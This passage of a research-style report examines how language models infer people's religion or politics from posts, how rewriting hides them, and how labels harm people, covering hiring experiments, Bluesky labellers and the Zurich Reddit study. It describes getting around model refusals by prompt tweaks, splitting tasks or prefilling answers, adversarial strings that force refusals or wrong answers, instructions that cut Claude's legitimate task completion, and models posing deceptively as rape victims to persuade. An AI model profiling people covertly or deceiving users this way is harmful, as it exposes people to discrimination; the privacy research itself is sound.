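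2. A second model, the anonymiser, reads the text and those reasons. It edits the passages that gave the traits away, either deleting the clues or making them less specific.
3. The adversary tries again on the edited text, without seeing earlier versions.
4. The two models repeat these steps until the adversary can no longer infer the traits, or until they reach a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose hill_repeats drafts this post: "Third week of 10 pm starts and still sluggish. Back to mornings on the 20th." The adversary infers that he may be fasting for Ramadan, because the late runs last for a fixed period with a known end date. The anonymiser changes the post to "Still sluggish on my late runs. I prefer mornings." The adversary now infers nothing about his religion, so the process stops.

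Staab and colleagues tested adversarial anonymisation on 426 Reddit profiles of up to about 700 words each. From the original text, GPT-4 inferred 86.7 per cent of the traits correctly. Microsoft's commercial anonymiser, which masks names, places and similar items, reduced this only to 66.3 per cent. Adversarial anonymisation, with GPT-4 as both adversary and anonymiser, reduced it to 45.3 per cent after three rounds and 41.6 per cent after five. Giving the anonymiser the adversary's reasons helped, since without them about ten percentage points more of the traits were still exposed after five rounds.

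Broad traits were harder to hide than specific ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city for 1.3 per cent of the profiles where a city was known, but it still named the right country 46.1 per cent of the time. Sometimes the model could infer a trait from the topic alone. It guessed that the writer of a post about shades of lipstick was a woman, even after the anonymiser had removed every direct sign of gender. Staab and colleagues leave open whether such a post counts as anonymous. Party is a similarly broad trait, and Lee and colleagues found that models infer it from the subjects people discuss, so rewriting may hide a person's party less well than their home town.

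More recently, *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gave the anonymiser more precise directions. Its method, TRACE, finds the words that matter most to a guess by using a small model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each word influences the next step of the model's output. The anonymiser then gets those words along with the adversary's reasoning. The table gives the percentage of traits that two stronger models still inferred correctly from two sets of invented posts after GPT-4o had anonymised them.

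| | Short conversations, GPT-4o guessing | Short conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro guessing | Reddit-style threads, GPT-4o guessing | Reddit-style threads, Gemini 2.5 Pro guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 71 | 68 | 71 | 68 |
| Method of Staab and colleagues | 26 | 26 | 42 | 44 |
| TRACE | 27 | 24 | 34 | 35 |

TRACE helped mainly on the Reddit-style threads, where the models still inferred about a third of the traits. Both teams tested the same eight traits as Wang and colleagues, so neither measured how well rewriting hides a person's political party or religion.

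Yan and colleagues also point out that rewriting a post does not stop a program from producing an answer. When a trait has only a few possible values, a model will still pick one even if the rewriting has removed every clue. If a program must choose between two parties, its label for a perfectly rewritten post will be right about half the time. The writer's real opinion is protected, but the writer is still labelled.

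Staab and colleagues argue that better models will improve anonymisers as well as adversaries, and their results for models of different sizes support this. People who post are still at a disadvantage, because a post stays the same after publication while adversaries can analyse it later with a better model.

### What rewriting costs

Fifty people compared rewritten texts with the originals and scored how well they preserved the meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's rewrites scored 0.73 and Microsoft's masked texts scored 0.47. GPT-4's score fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. With GPT-4, the method costs under 3.5 US cents per comment per round.

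Removing the clue from some posts defeats their purpose. harbour_wren wants to sell a Taylor Swift ticket and has to name the concert to find a buyer. The rewritten version of hill_repeats's post leaves out the start time, so other runners cannot compare it with their own.

Rewriting can also remove too much. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) studied anonymisers small enough to run on a user's own computer and found that repeated rounds of rewriting kept removing detail while improving privacy less and less. One small model, SEAL, hid traits very well, but its text scored only 0.46 for usefulness, against 0.88 for the study's own method, which also checks whether further edits are worthwhile. Another method hid traits by inventing false ones, so the rewritten text included things the original writers had never said.

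Researchers are working on small models because cleaning a draft with a large commercial model gives the company the clues that the author wants to hide. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) trains a small model on examples of larger models going through the rounds described above, until it can guess, rewrite and judge the result by itself. *GRASP* (2026) develops the same approach further. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which anyone can download, nearly matched GPT-4 as an anonymiser, but a model of that size is too large for most home computers.

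### Text that makes a model refuse or answer wrongly

Yan and colleagues also tried adding a string of characters to the end of an unchanged post to make a model decline to answer. Their program finds a string by starting with a short phrase and replacing parts of it at random, keeping each change that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "I" and then continue with a word such as "cannot". On four downloadable models, these strings alone cut correct guesses from roughly half to less than 7 per cent, and combining them with TRACE cut correct guesses to less than 5 per cent.

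The search for a string requires the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, so the researchers could not run it against GPT-4o or Gemini. A string found for one model often worked on related models. However, anyone who notices an odd string at the end of a post can delete it before giving the post to the model.

One model, Qwen2.5, tended to answer anyway, so the researchers searched for strings that make it answer wrongly, such as "male" for a woman. These strings reduced its correct guesses from 57.5 to 10.3 per cent. A wrong answer counts as a success in this test, but a person whose religion a program gets wrong is still on a list, under a religion that may cause them just as much trouble.

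### Clues that an author cannot rewrite

Rewriting works on drafts, but most of what people have revealed is already public. Users can edit or delete their old posts but not the copies others have made. Several large public data dumps already contained the Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues used. In July 2024, X began letting users opt out of having their posts used to train its AI model, but according to Alizadeh and colleagues, the opt-out does not apply to data the company had already collected and processed.

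Checking each new post separately would not have helped hill_repeats either, because the adversary would find nothing in a single log and the process would end in the first round. hill_repeats would have to submit all three years of logs at once, and by then he could hide the pattern only by rewriting posts that others may have copied.

Follows and likes can also reveal a person's group affiliation, and they contain no text to rewrite. In addition, hill_repeats cannot rewrite the posts of the six runners who write openly about fasting.

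### Limits on access to posts

Platforms can make it harder to collect posts. Lermen and colleagues consider this the most effective short-term measure, though they did not test it. They recommend limiting how fast a program can request user data, detecting automated copying and restricting bulk exports.

A rate limit slows the copying of a whole platform much more than the copying of a small group. If a platform lets each visitor open 100 profiles an hour, copying a million profiles would take 10,000 hours, or more than a year, but copying those of a forum's 500 regular members would take five hours. Someone using 50 visitor accounts could copy the million in under nine days, so the limit is of little use unless the platform can recognise that the 50 accounts belong to the same person.

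Many platforms now restrict or charge for the interfaces that let programs download posts. Alizadeh and colleagues note that this has left researchers short of data. It did not stop the browsing models in their tests, which searched the web instead. The restrictions therefore hindered academics who wanted large samples more than someone looking up one person. Alizadeh and colleagues recommend that AI companies disable this kind of lookup in their public products but keep it available to verified researchers.

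Users can also make their accounts private, which keeps strangers from reading new posts. However, Zheleva and Getoor's early work on Facebook and Flickr showed that friendships and group memberships often stayed visible and revealed personal information about some users with private accounts.

### How often models refuse

Companies can train their language models to refuse requests to profile someone. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) tested models on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to be profiled, and measured the refusal rate, the share of attempts in which a model declined to answer.

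Yan and colleagues note that requests to guess someone's age or politics do not usually trigger refusals, and GPT-4o, o3 and Llama never refused in Alizadeh and colleagues' tests. Such requests look like ordinary text analysis, whereas a model can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions from its wording.

The most detailed figures come from Ko and colleagues, who asked models to find the one person who appeared in both of two small tables, one anonymous and one not. They tried 20 cases for each of three kinds of clue, with and without naming the person to look for. The three models tested (o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) refused 19 of the 360 requests, about 5 per cent. GPT-5 had the highest rate, refusing 25 per cent of requests to find a named person from places and times. Ko and colleagues suggest that this combination looks more like tracking someone. When they asked for an ordinary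 analysis of the same tables, no model refused, although Claude 4.5 often identified the person anyway. Since the tests used tables, refusal rates for social-media posts could be different.

The models refused much more often when Ko and colleagues gave them standing instructions not to link anonymous records to people. When a request named the target, the rate of correct links fell from 98 to 3 per cent for Claude 4.5 and from 85 to 2 per cent for GPT-5. Claude also became much worse at the legitimate part of the work. Its task-completion score fell from 0.99 to 0.45, while GPT-5's fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. A hospital could use such instructions to protect its patients' records, but someone who intends to identify people would leave them out.

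Refusals are easy to get around. Some models refused to help Lermen and colleagues identify people, but small changes to the prompt overcame this. Their method also splits the work into steps that each look like normal use, such as summarising a profile or ranking a list of candidates, so a company monitoring its customers would have trouble noticing their combined purpose. Someone compiling a list of Muslim runners could likewise ask a model to tabulate start times by date, then compare the table with a calendar themselves.

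Newer models may behave differently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) describes multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance, which could catch requests whose purpose becomes clear only gradually. The company reports that Sonnet 5 responds to potentially harmful requests about as well as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and tends to raise concerns about their purpose earlier.

### Models that anyone can download

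Refusals, monitoring and protective instructions all depend on a company that runs the model and can see how people use it, so they don't work against someone who downloads a model and runs it privately. Lermen and colleagues point out that users can remove the safeguards from such models and that nobody monitors how they use them. Even Llama-3.1-8B, the small model in Lee and colleagues' tests, inferred parties better than chance.

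Rewriting still helps, because it removes clues from the text whichever model reads it. Yan and colleagues showed that added strings that make a model refuse also work on downloadable models, but whoever runs such a model can delete the string or write the start of the model's answer so that it never begins with a refusal. Rate limits and private accounts also work against downloadable models, but only until someone has copied the posts. If somebody copied the running forum before hill_repeats deleted his logs, they can run any model on those logs, as often as they like, without asking the forum or an AI company.

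## Field experiments: how people are treated once their affiliation is visible

A stranger who labels the user hill_repeats as Muslim harms him mainly if someone then treats him differently. Economists test for such treatment with correspondence experiments. They send employers applications from invented people who differ in one trait, such as religion, and count the callbacks, usually invitations to an interview. Because the economists randomly choose which version each employer gets, a gap in callbacks too large to be due to chance must come from the trait or from what employers infer from it.

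### Religion and sexual orientation on a profile

Acquisti and Fong (2016), in *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, applied for more than 4,000 American jobs in 2013 on behalf of four invented men, sending one application to each employer. The four résumés described the same education and career and mentioned neither religion nor sexual orientation. The men's Facebook profiles used the same photograph, but each presented its owner as Christian, Muslim, gay or straight. The names were unique on Facebook, so a search would lead to the right profile. Employers could learn a candidate's religion or sexual orientation only by looking him up.

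The gay candidate got callbacks from 10.7 per cent of employers and the straight candidate from 10.6 per cent. The Christian candidate got callbacks from 12.6 per cent and the Muslim candidate from 11.0 per cent, about 13 per cent fewer. With roughly 1,045 applications per candidate, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about one percentage point in the Muslim candidate's favour to more than four points against him.

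Most employers probably never saw the profiles, which shrinks any measured effect. Acquisti and Fong estimated from Google and LinkedIn statistics that at least 10 per cent of employers searched for the candidates, and more likely 29 per cent. If the whole gap in callbacks between Christian and Muslim candidates came from that 29 per cent, the gap among those employers would be nearly six points. Equal callbacks for the gay and straight candidates could therefore mean that employers were unbiased or that too few looked for bias to show. Acquisti and Fong could identify 121 employers who had searched. These employers called back 17 of 31 Christian applications and 9 of 28 Muslim ones, a gap that is significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

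Surveys had found more hostility to Muslims among Republicans, so Acquisti and Fong also compared places by how they voted in the 2012 presidential election. The table gives callback rates in per cent.

| Location of employer | Christian | Muslim |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most Republican states | 17.3 | 2.3 |
| Strongly Republican counties | 22.6 | 6.3 |
| Ten most Democratic states (including Washington, DC) | 11.6 | 11.7 |
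| Strongly Democratic counties | 12.1 | 12.4 |

The gaps in Republican areas are statistically significant, and the state result survived when the researchers added controls or dropped any single state. But that result rests on very few callbacks. In the Republican states, the Christian candidate got nine callbacks from 52 applications and the Muslim candidate got one from 44, so three more calls to the Muslim candidate would have nearly halved the gap. Acquisti and Fong calculate that if 30 per cent of employers searched for candidates online, a gap that size would require those employers to call back about 52 per cent of the Christians and 2 per cent of the Muslims. Employers there may have searched more often than elsewhere, or the small sample may exaggerate their bias. Researchers also cannot assign a state's politics at random, so the link between Republican voting and bias is a correlation,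 as a Carnegie Mellon University summary points out.

Some of the gap between the Muslim and Christian candidates came from favouring Christians. Acquisti and Fong used the gay and straight candidates, whose profiles did not mention religion, as a benchmark. The Muslim candidate did significantly worse than the benchmark in Republican states, and the Christian candidate did significantly better in Republican counties. Leaving religion off a profile in these places would therefore have helped a Muslim applicant but hurt a Christian one.

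The Muslim candidate's profile also listed Arabic among his languages, so some employers may have reacted to his presumed origins. Devos, Lippens and Baert (2026) note in *Religion Versus Religiosity* that researchers rarely study religious discrimination in hiring separately from ethnic discrimination.

### Origin on a profile

A French experiment suggests that a language listed on a Facebook profile can greatly affect how employers treat an applicant. For *Can Social Media Lead to Labor Market Discrimination?* (2017), Manant, Pajak and Soulié applied for accounting jobs around Paris as two invented men with French names and identical résumés. One man's profile listed a French home town and Italian as a language, and the other's listed Marrakech and Moroccan Arabic. The experiment tested perceived origin rather than affiliation with a group such as a party or church, but the trait was again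 visible only to employers who looked at the profile.

Between March and September 2012, the applicant with the French profile got 49 callbacks from 230 applications (21.3 per cent), and the applicant with the Moroccan profile got 31 from 232 (13.4 per cent). If employers had treated the two alike, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 40. Manant and colleagues conclude that Facebook has become a source of information for most recruiters. Their figures support a weaker claim, since an eight-point gap requires only about eight employers in 100 to have looked at the profiles and changed their minds.

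In December 2012, Facebook moved languages from the front page of a profile to a second tab but kept the home town on the front page. The researchers had already switched to a new pair of names by then. Over the next four months, the Moroccan candidate got callbacks from 13.0 per cent of employers and the French candidate from 8.3 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Manant and colleagues infer that recruiters seldom look beyond the front page. This would explain why the Moroccan candidate's rate rose from 7.1 per cent, but not why the French candidate's fell from 16.0 per cent, so something besides the layout must have affected the figures.

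### Party on a résumé

Gift and Gift (2014), in *Does Politics Influence Hiring?*, tested the effect of party affiliation, the kind of label a program might attach to harbour_wren. They sent three résumés from equally qualified applicants to each of 400 job listings in two American counties, one strongly conservative and one strongly liberal. One applicant had worked on John McCain's Republican presidential campaign, one on Barack Obama's Democratic campaign, and one for a trade organisation with no party link.

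| Callback rate, per cent | Republican | No party | Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative county | 19.7 | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Liberal county | 7.7 | 9.6 | 10.1 |

In the conservative county, Democrats had to send about seven résumés for each callback, and Republicans about five. Across both counties, applicants who showed that they belonged to the local minority party reliably got fewer callbacks than those who showed no party, but the evidence that belonging to the majority party helped was mixed. Acquisti and Fong report that the gap between the parties was significant in the conservative county but not in the liberal one, even with a one-tailed test, which makes significance easier to reach by counting only differences in the predicted direction.

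Two fairly urban counties cannot represent the United States, and all the applicants were college-educated men with names that most people would take to be white. Working for a campaign also signals much more commitment than voting. *The state of hiring discrimination*, a meta-analysis of correspondence experiments (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021), found that employers who seemed to penalise gay applicants were reacting mainly to the applicants' membership of a gay-rights organisation. If employers likewise dislike political activism more than they dislike the other party's voters, Gift and Gift's figures overstate how much the label "probably votes Democratic" alone would hurt harbour_wren's job prospects.

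For years there was little research to compare with their study. Moens and colleagues at Ghent University point out that a meta-analysis of hiring experiments from 2005 to 2020 included only one field experiment on political affiliation.

In a later and much larger experiment, reported in *Political discrimination in hiring*, Sinclair and Granberg (2026) sent 11,461 fictitious applications to Swedish employers after the 2022 general election. Listing a political affiliation reduced the chance of a positive response by about two percentage points. Employers penalised applicants from both left and right parties, though on the right the penalty came from the populist Sweden Democrats. Sinclair and Granberg found no penalty in rural areas, and Arab men did better when they listed a party. Perhaps involvement in a Swedish party reassured employers who would otherwise have assumed something worse,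 but the result shows that a label's effect depends on who the applicant is. Vesper (2026), in *Differences in Hireability Ratings Based on Political Orientation*, notes that earlier studies had mostly used white male applicants, so they could not have detected this difference.

*Politics At Work* (Colonnelli, Pinho Neto and Teso, 2022) found that business owners in Brazil are considerably more likely to employ people from their own party. This is partly because people of the same party tend to know one another, but several tests, including a field experiment, indicated that owners' own politics mattered too.

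Callbacks measure only the first decision in hiring. In an online experiment reported in *Partisan Discrimination in Hiring* (Abel, Robbett and Stone, 2025), American partisans acted as employers and chose the highest wage they would offer each candidate, which was 7.5 per cent lower for supporters of the other party. Sinclair, Nilsson and Agerström, in *Judging Job Applicants by Their Politics*, asked 973 working Americans to rate applicants. Political difference had a moderate effect on their willingness to hire someone and a large effect on their willingness to cooperate or socialise with that person. A labelled employee could therefore have trouble with colleagues, which callback studies don't measure.

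### Scholarships and other decisions

In the best-known experiment outside hiring, from *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines*, Iyengar and Westwood (2015) told 1,021 American adults that a committee could not decide between two finalists for a scholarship from an anonymous donor. Some participants chose between the presidents of a school's Young Democrats and Young Republicans, and others chose between a white and a black student. The researchers randomly varied the students' grades.

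Among Democrats, 202 of 255 chose the Democratic student, and among Republicans, 96 of 120 chose the Republican, about 80 per cent in each case. Grades made no significant difference. Even when the Republican student had better grades, the estimated chance that a Democrat would pick him was 30 per cent (confidence interval 20 to 44 per cent). In the race task, by contrast, white participants chose the black student slightly more often than the white one.

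Iyengar and Westwood conclude that Americans discriminate more by party than by race, but the comparison may partly reflect what people are willing to reveal, since survey respondents know that racial bias looks bad. The researchers argue that no social norm restrains hostility to the other party. However, Shafranek (2020) found evidence in a survey experiment that there may be some norms against letting politics affect non-political decisions. The scholarship choice was also hypothetical, as Iyengar and Westwood acknowledge, although partisans also favoured their own side in games where they could share $10 with a stranger.

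Evidence from dating and housing is less direct. Iyengar and Westwood cite research on an online dating site where men and women from the same party were more likely to reply to each other. Party wasn't randomly assigned, so shared interests could explain some of this. Manant and colleagues cite an experiment on short-term rentals in which hosts accepted guests with typically African American names eight percentage points less often than other guests. This shows discrimination by race, not by party or religion. None of the experiments described here measured online harassment.

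### When a program supplies the label

The applicants were all invented, so none of the labels was true, and employers reacted only to what they believed. This suggests that a false label can harm someone as much as a true one if the employer believes it. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the better classifier labelled 17,900 people as members of a group, although 9,900 of them were not. If each of the 17,900 applied for one job and the label reduced the chance of a callback by two percentage points, as in Sweden, they would lose about 358 callbacks in total, 198 of them among non-members.

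This assumes that employers would believe a program as readily as a résumé. They might discount its guess, particularly if they knew how often it was wrong. Acquisti and Fong acknowledge that employers may partly have been judging a candidate's decision to post about his religion, rather than the religion itself. harbour_wren never decided to announce her politics, so an employer could not hold that decision against her, though a suspicious one might wonder why she had kept quiet.

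A program could also increase discrimination by telling employers about affiliations they would not have looked up themselves. Most employers in Acquisti and Fong's experiment apparently did not search for the candidate online, and Manant and colleagues suspect that even one extra click deterred recruiters in France. A screening report that printed "Muslim" beside a name would reach employers who would never have opened hill_repeats's running logs.

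Some researchers have begun to run correspondence experiments in which a language model takes the place of the institution. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tests whether six AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, treat otherwise identical users differently when they reveal a randomly assigned political identity before asking a question. Here too, the users disclose their politics, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a wrong guess.

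An experiment on inferred labels would have to vary where the label comes from as well as what it is. Recruiters could receive the same résumé for harbour_wren with one of four screening reports:

- a report that does not mention politics
- a report quoting her own statement that she is a Democrat
- a report in which a program guesses that she is a Democrat
- a report with the same guess and a warning that the program is wrong about three people in ten.

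Comparing how recruiters respond to her statement and to the program's guess would show whether they trust the program less than they trust her. The warning would show whether they take the program's possible errors into account. A separate test could offer recruiters the program without a report and measure how many choose to use it. Apparently nobody has published such an experiment, although one may exist, since relevant work is spread across economics, psychology and computer science.

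An experiment to measure the effect of a label would have to be large. If the callback rate is 12 per cent and a label reduces it to 10, researchers need about 3,800 applications per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Four versions would take more than 15,000 applications, about a third more than Sinclair and Granberg sent. Testing whether recruiters penalise applicants less when the label is an uncertain guess would take even more, because the difference between a two-point and a one-point penalty is smaller than the two-point penalty itself.

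## Observed use on social platforms: moderators, labelling services and researchers

Volunteer moderators, hobbyists, companies and academics already label real accounts with group affiliations, often without telling the account holders. Some use language models, while others rely on records, older software or their own judgement.

### A ban backed by a model's analysis

On 4 May 2026, a developer of software for the fediverse, a network of independently run servers that exchange posts, alleged on a fediverse forum that moderators on some popular servers were profiling users politically. According to the post, a script sent a user's comment history to OpenAI's GPT-5.3-mini, asked for evidence of one particular ideology and "any related political ideology tropes", and received an assessment of hundreds of comments. The developer withheld the names of the servers, the people and the ideology.

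An administrator of one server described events differently. The administrator said a moderator had written a script that downloads a person's public comments into a text file, which saves paging through them after a complaint. Any user could run it without special access. The administrator had given such files to a language model "just a handful of times" as a test. A couple of the summaries agreed with the administrator's own reading and a couple were "way off base", so the administrator decided not to rely on them. The administrator added that people made every decision and nobody scanned users automatically.

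The developer then posted a screenshot of the server's public moderation log, in which the administrator had linked to one of these analyses as grounds for a ban. The administrator admitted this and said the analysis had matched their own assessment. The ideology at issue was Zionism, which other users said the server's rules forbid. The administrator maintained that the banned user was a Zionist by that user's own definition.

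At least one administrator used a language model to look for a political affiliation in an account's comments and published the result beside the ban. The other claims are uncertain. The developer narrowed the claim from several servers to "at least one admin". Other users said that the model ran on the moderators' own equipment and that the mention of GPT was a joke, so it is unclear whether any comments went to OpenAI. The developer also asked whether private messages had gone to OpenAI, but offered no evidence that they had. Several users accused the developer of pursuing a feud with these servers. The link to the analysis later stopped working for some readers.

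The wording the developer reported would bias any model's answer, because asking for evidence of an ideology implies that there is some, and language models tend to give the answer the user seems to want. If the moderator instead asked what political opinions, if any, the person had expressed, the model could more easily answer that there were none or quote comments that conflicted with that ideology.

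Long comment histories make the bias worse. Suppose a model wrongly flags only one in 100 comments by people who don't hold the ideology. Someone in that group with 500 comments would have about five flagged, and a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one. A moderator who reads those five together, without the other 495, will probably see a pattern.

Comparing a model's analysis with one's own opinion doesn't show whether the analysis is reliable. By the administrator's account, the tests produced about as many bad summaries as good ones, and the one in the log was a good one. If moderators cite a model's analysis only when it agrees with them, it adds nothing to their opinion except an appearance of independent support. They could test the model by running the same request on users who they know do not hold the ideology and counting how often it produces "evidence".

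Moderators have reasons to read people's post histories. A server that openly bans certain political views needs someone to judge them, and one ambiguous comment may not be enough evidence. Several users pointed out that everything on the fediverse is public and that anyone could put it through a model. The developer answered that people who object can move to another server, but they would first need to know what their moderators are doing. Participants in a study of AI on decentralised social media by Zhang, Zhao and Wang (2026) set similar conditions, including transparency, human accountability and the ability to reverse decisions. A person was behind the ban, and it appeared in a public log, which let the developer prove it, but the server had not announced that its moderators were trying out a model.

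### Bluesky's labellers

In March 2024 the social network Bluesky began letting anyone run a labeller, a service that attaches short labels to posts or accounts. The operator defines each label and chooses whether, by default, it shows a note, displays a warning or hides the content. Operators can use Bluesky's free moderation software or write their own, and Bluesky suggests AI models as one way to produce labels. Users choose which labellers to subscribe to and how their app treats each label, but Bluesky's own labeller is compulsory in its app.

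On Bluesky, only subscribers see a volunteer labeller's tags in the app, and the subscriptions are private. However, Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2024) explain in *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* that each labeller publishes its tags as a stream that anyone can read without logging in. If a labeller tagged harbour_wren as a Democrat, most of her neighbours would never notice, but an employer could download the names of everyone with that tag.

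A person who objects to a label can appeal, but the appeal goes to the labeller that applied it. Bluesky treats appeals as a type of report, and labellers don't have to accept reports. To withdraw a label, the labeller publishes it again with a mark that cancels it. The app then stops showing the label, but anyone who copied the labeller's stream earlier still has the original.

Few of the early labels were about people. By 1 May 2024, 62 accounts had declared themselves labellers, but only 36 had issued a label. Volunteers issued 1,082,207 labels that April, 88.7 per cent of the total. The busiest volunteer service tagged posts whose images lacked a text description, and another tagged spoilers for a video game. Only 7,601 of the labelled objects, or 0.23 per cent, were accounts. The most common labels on accounts were for removal by the company, spam, AI-generated images, impersonation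 and transphobia, the last of which was applied to 311 accounts. The transphobia label is the closest of the five to an affiliation, because it is a judgement about someone's views.

Labellers rarely confirmed one another's judgements. Balduf and colleagues found only nine objects that two labellers had given the same label, partly because labellers use different words for similar things. The system has since grown. Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026), in *Open or Blocked Skies*, counted 307 active labellers in April 2025.

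### Labels from records and labels from inference

The best-known labeller of people tags British public figures with the private school they attended and its current fees, as the software developer Simon Willison describes in *Private School Labeler on Bluesky*. It doesn't infer anything from their posts. Others can look up where someone went to school, so if a label is wrong, perhaps because two people share a name, the person can say which school they attended and the labeller can check.

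harbour_wren could not correct a label of "Democrat" in the same way, because no record shows her opinions. A labeller that mixed the two kinds of tag would make the guesses look as reliable as the facts, since both appear on a profile as the same small badge.

Readers may infer more from a label than the records behind it show. Some people tagged with a school were unhappy about it, and one comment pointed out that the families of scholarship pupils may not have been rich. The creator deliberately includes these pupils, arguing that the schools give all their pupils an advantage later in life. The tag is accurate about the school, but a reader who sees the fees may wrongly assume the family was rich. Another labeller shows American politicians' main donors, using data from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. Readers have to work out for themselves whether the recorded donations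 influenced a vote.

Willison was delighted by the school labeller but saw clear opportunities for abuse. He argued that because people must opt in to see the labels, the service is not very different from a separate web page about the same accounts. This defence is reasonable for labels on public figures but weaker for labels on private individuals, because a web page listing harbour_wren's neighbours by party would also harm them.

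### Blocklists

Bluesky also lets anyone create a blocklist, a list of accounts that others can subscribe to. Subscribers block everyone on the list, including accounts its creator adds later. Anyone can see who is on a list and who subscribes to it. Bluesky doesn't notify people when someone lists them, though they can check for themselves or use outside tools. A listed person who objects has to persuade the creator to remove them or ask the company to act against the list.

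Sokoto and colleagues found 39,589 blocklists on Bluesky in April 2025. A quarter were empty and more than half had no subscribers. The lists in use included 8.78 per cent of Bluesky's users, or about three million accounts, and 2.52 per cent of users subscribed to at least one. Only 0.043 per cent of users had created one of these lists. Just 79 people had created the 100 most popular, which reached 66.3 per cent of subscribers, so one careless or malicious creator can affect what many people see.

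The researchers used ChatGPT to sort the lists by title and description. It classed 23.4 per cent as aimed at behaviour such as trolling and spam, 8.3 per cent as filters for content such as pornography, and 7.7 per cent as political or ideological. Most of the others had descriptions too vague to classify. Political lists have influence far out of proportion to their number. Six of the 15 lists with the most subscribers were political, with names such as "MAGA" (Donald Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again") and "Far right accounts". Together these six had 721,792 subscriptions.

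Putting someone on a list called "MAGA" labels them, but a reader of the list cannot tell whether its creator added them for declaring support for Trump, for a joke, or by mistake. Sokoto and colleagues cite users who complained that they had been put on lists despite posting little or nothing objectionable. They also found that 31.7 per cent of listed users had never posted, including some on lists meant to stop spam. This figure is not an error rate, because spammers' accounts can also be silent. Measuring the error rate would require checking a sample of listed accounts against each list's stated purpose.

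Blocklists also protect people. Someone facing a wave of harassment can subscribe to a list far more quickly than they can block hundreds of accounts, and everyone else can still see the blocked users' posts. Users had blocked 61.5 per cent of the accounts that the company eventually took down, individually or through lists. The researchers also scored each person's worst post for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.66 for listed users and 0.29 for people nobody had blocked. Listed users posted about 73 times as much, which gave them many more chances to write a toxic post, but the difference remained when the researchers compared blocked users with never-blocked users of similar visibility.

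Being listed does not seem to silence people. Sokoto and colleagues estimate that listed users posted more and gained followers over the next four weeks, perhaps because they were defiant and sympathisers began following them. Whatever got them listed may also have attracted attention. The study measured only activity on Bluesky, so it could not detect an employer reading the list. Bono, Liu and colleagues warn in *Self-Moderation in the Decentralized Era* that blocks on Bluesky may carry stigma or lead to public shaming because they are public.

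List creators could also use software to find new people to add. To understand what different lists had in common, Sokoto and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 858 lists to tell its members from other users. Half the programs had an AUC above 0.95, so they nearly always ranked a member above a non-member. But the researchers used equal numbers of members and non-members. On a whole platform, non-members far outnumber members, so a program that did well in these tests could still add mostly the wrong people.

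### Finding like-minded people

People can use group affiliation to find others as well as to avoid them. Bluesky lets users build custom feeds that select posts by topic or author, and Balduf and colleagues counted 40,398 of these feeds in 2024. Some of the active, well-liked feeds serve particular communities, such as Blacksky for Black users. hill_repeats might enjoy a feed of posts about running during Ramadan.

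A feed for runners who are fasting doesn't need to guess anyone's religion, because it can select posts that mention fasting. Its creator would need to infer religion only to include people who never mentioned fasting, and those people are the most likely to object. The creator could instead invite runners to add themselves.

### Facebook's political labels

Facebook was assigning political labels to its users years before ordinary people could do so with a language model. It categorised people by their activity so that advertisers could choose whom to reach. For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 963 American adults with Facebook accounts and directed them to the page listing their own categories. Seventy-four per cent had not known that Facebook kept such a list.

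Facebook had given 51 per cent of the users surveyed a political label. Of these, 73 per cent said the label was very or somewhat accurate and 27 per cent said it was not. Facebook had also assigned 21 per cent a "multicultural affinity", meaning an interest in a racial or ethnic group, and 37 per cent of those said they had no strong affinity for the group. Users were judging a label they had just read, so some may have accepted a vague description that they would not have chosen themselves.

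Other users could not see these labels, and advertisers picked categories without receiving names. An advertiser could still learn some people's labels. If it showed an advertisement only to people labelled conservative, anyone who clicked on it and then entered their name on the advertiser's website revealed that label to the advertiser. Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced in 2021 that from January 2022 it would remove targeting options that referred to sensitive topics, including political affiliation and religion.

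### The Zurich experiment

In April 2025, moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been experimenting on its members without their knowledge. Over about four months, the researchers had posted 1,783 comments written by language models. Members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, so the researchers could count how often the models succeeded.

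For some of the comments, a model first read the posting history of the person who had started the discussion and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. A model then wrote a reply tailored to that profile. The users had neither given informed consent nor donated their data, but according to the researchers' draft paper, the researchers told the model in the prompt for this step that the users had done both, so it need not worry about privacy.

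The tailored replies earned a delta about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for replies based on the post alone and about 3 per cent for replies by ordinary members. The profiles therefore made the models' replies barely more persuasive. The guesses may have been wrong, the replies may have made poor use of them, or knowing someone's politics may help little when they have already explained their opinion. The researchers could not ask people whether the guesses were right without revealing the experiment.

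Most of the anger was about deception. The models had posed as a rape victim and as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the arguments they had proposed to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

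The university said its ethics committee had considered the project exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. It said this advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the lead researcher received a formal warning. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

The profiling attracted less attention than the invented identities, though it was harder to detect. A suspicious reader might have recognised that a model wrote a comment, but nobody could have noticed a model reading their old posts. The researchers could have built the same profiles without posting anything.

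### What researchers owe the people they label

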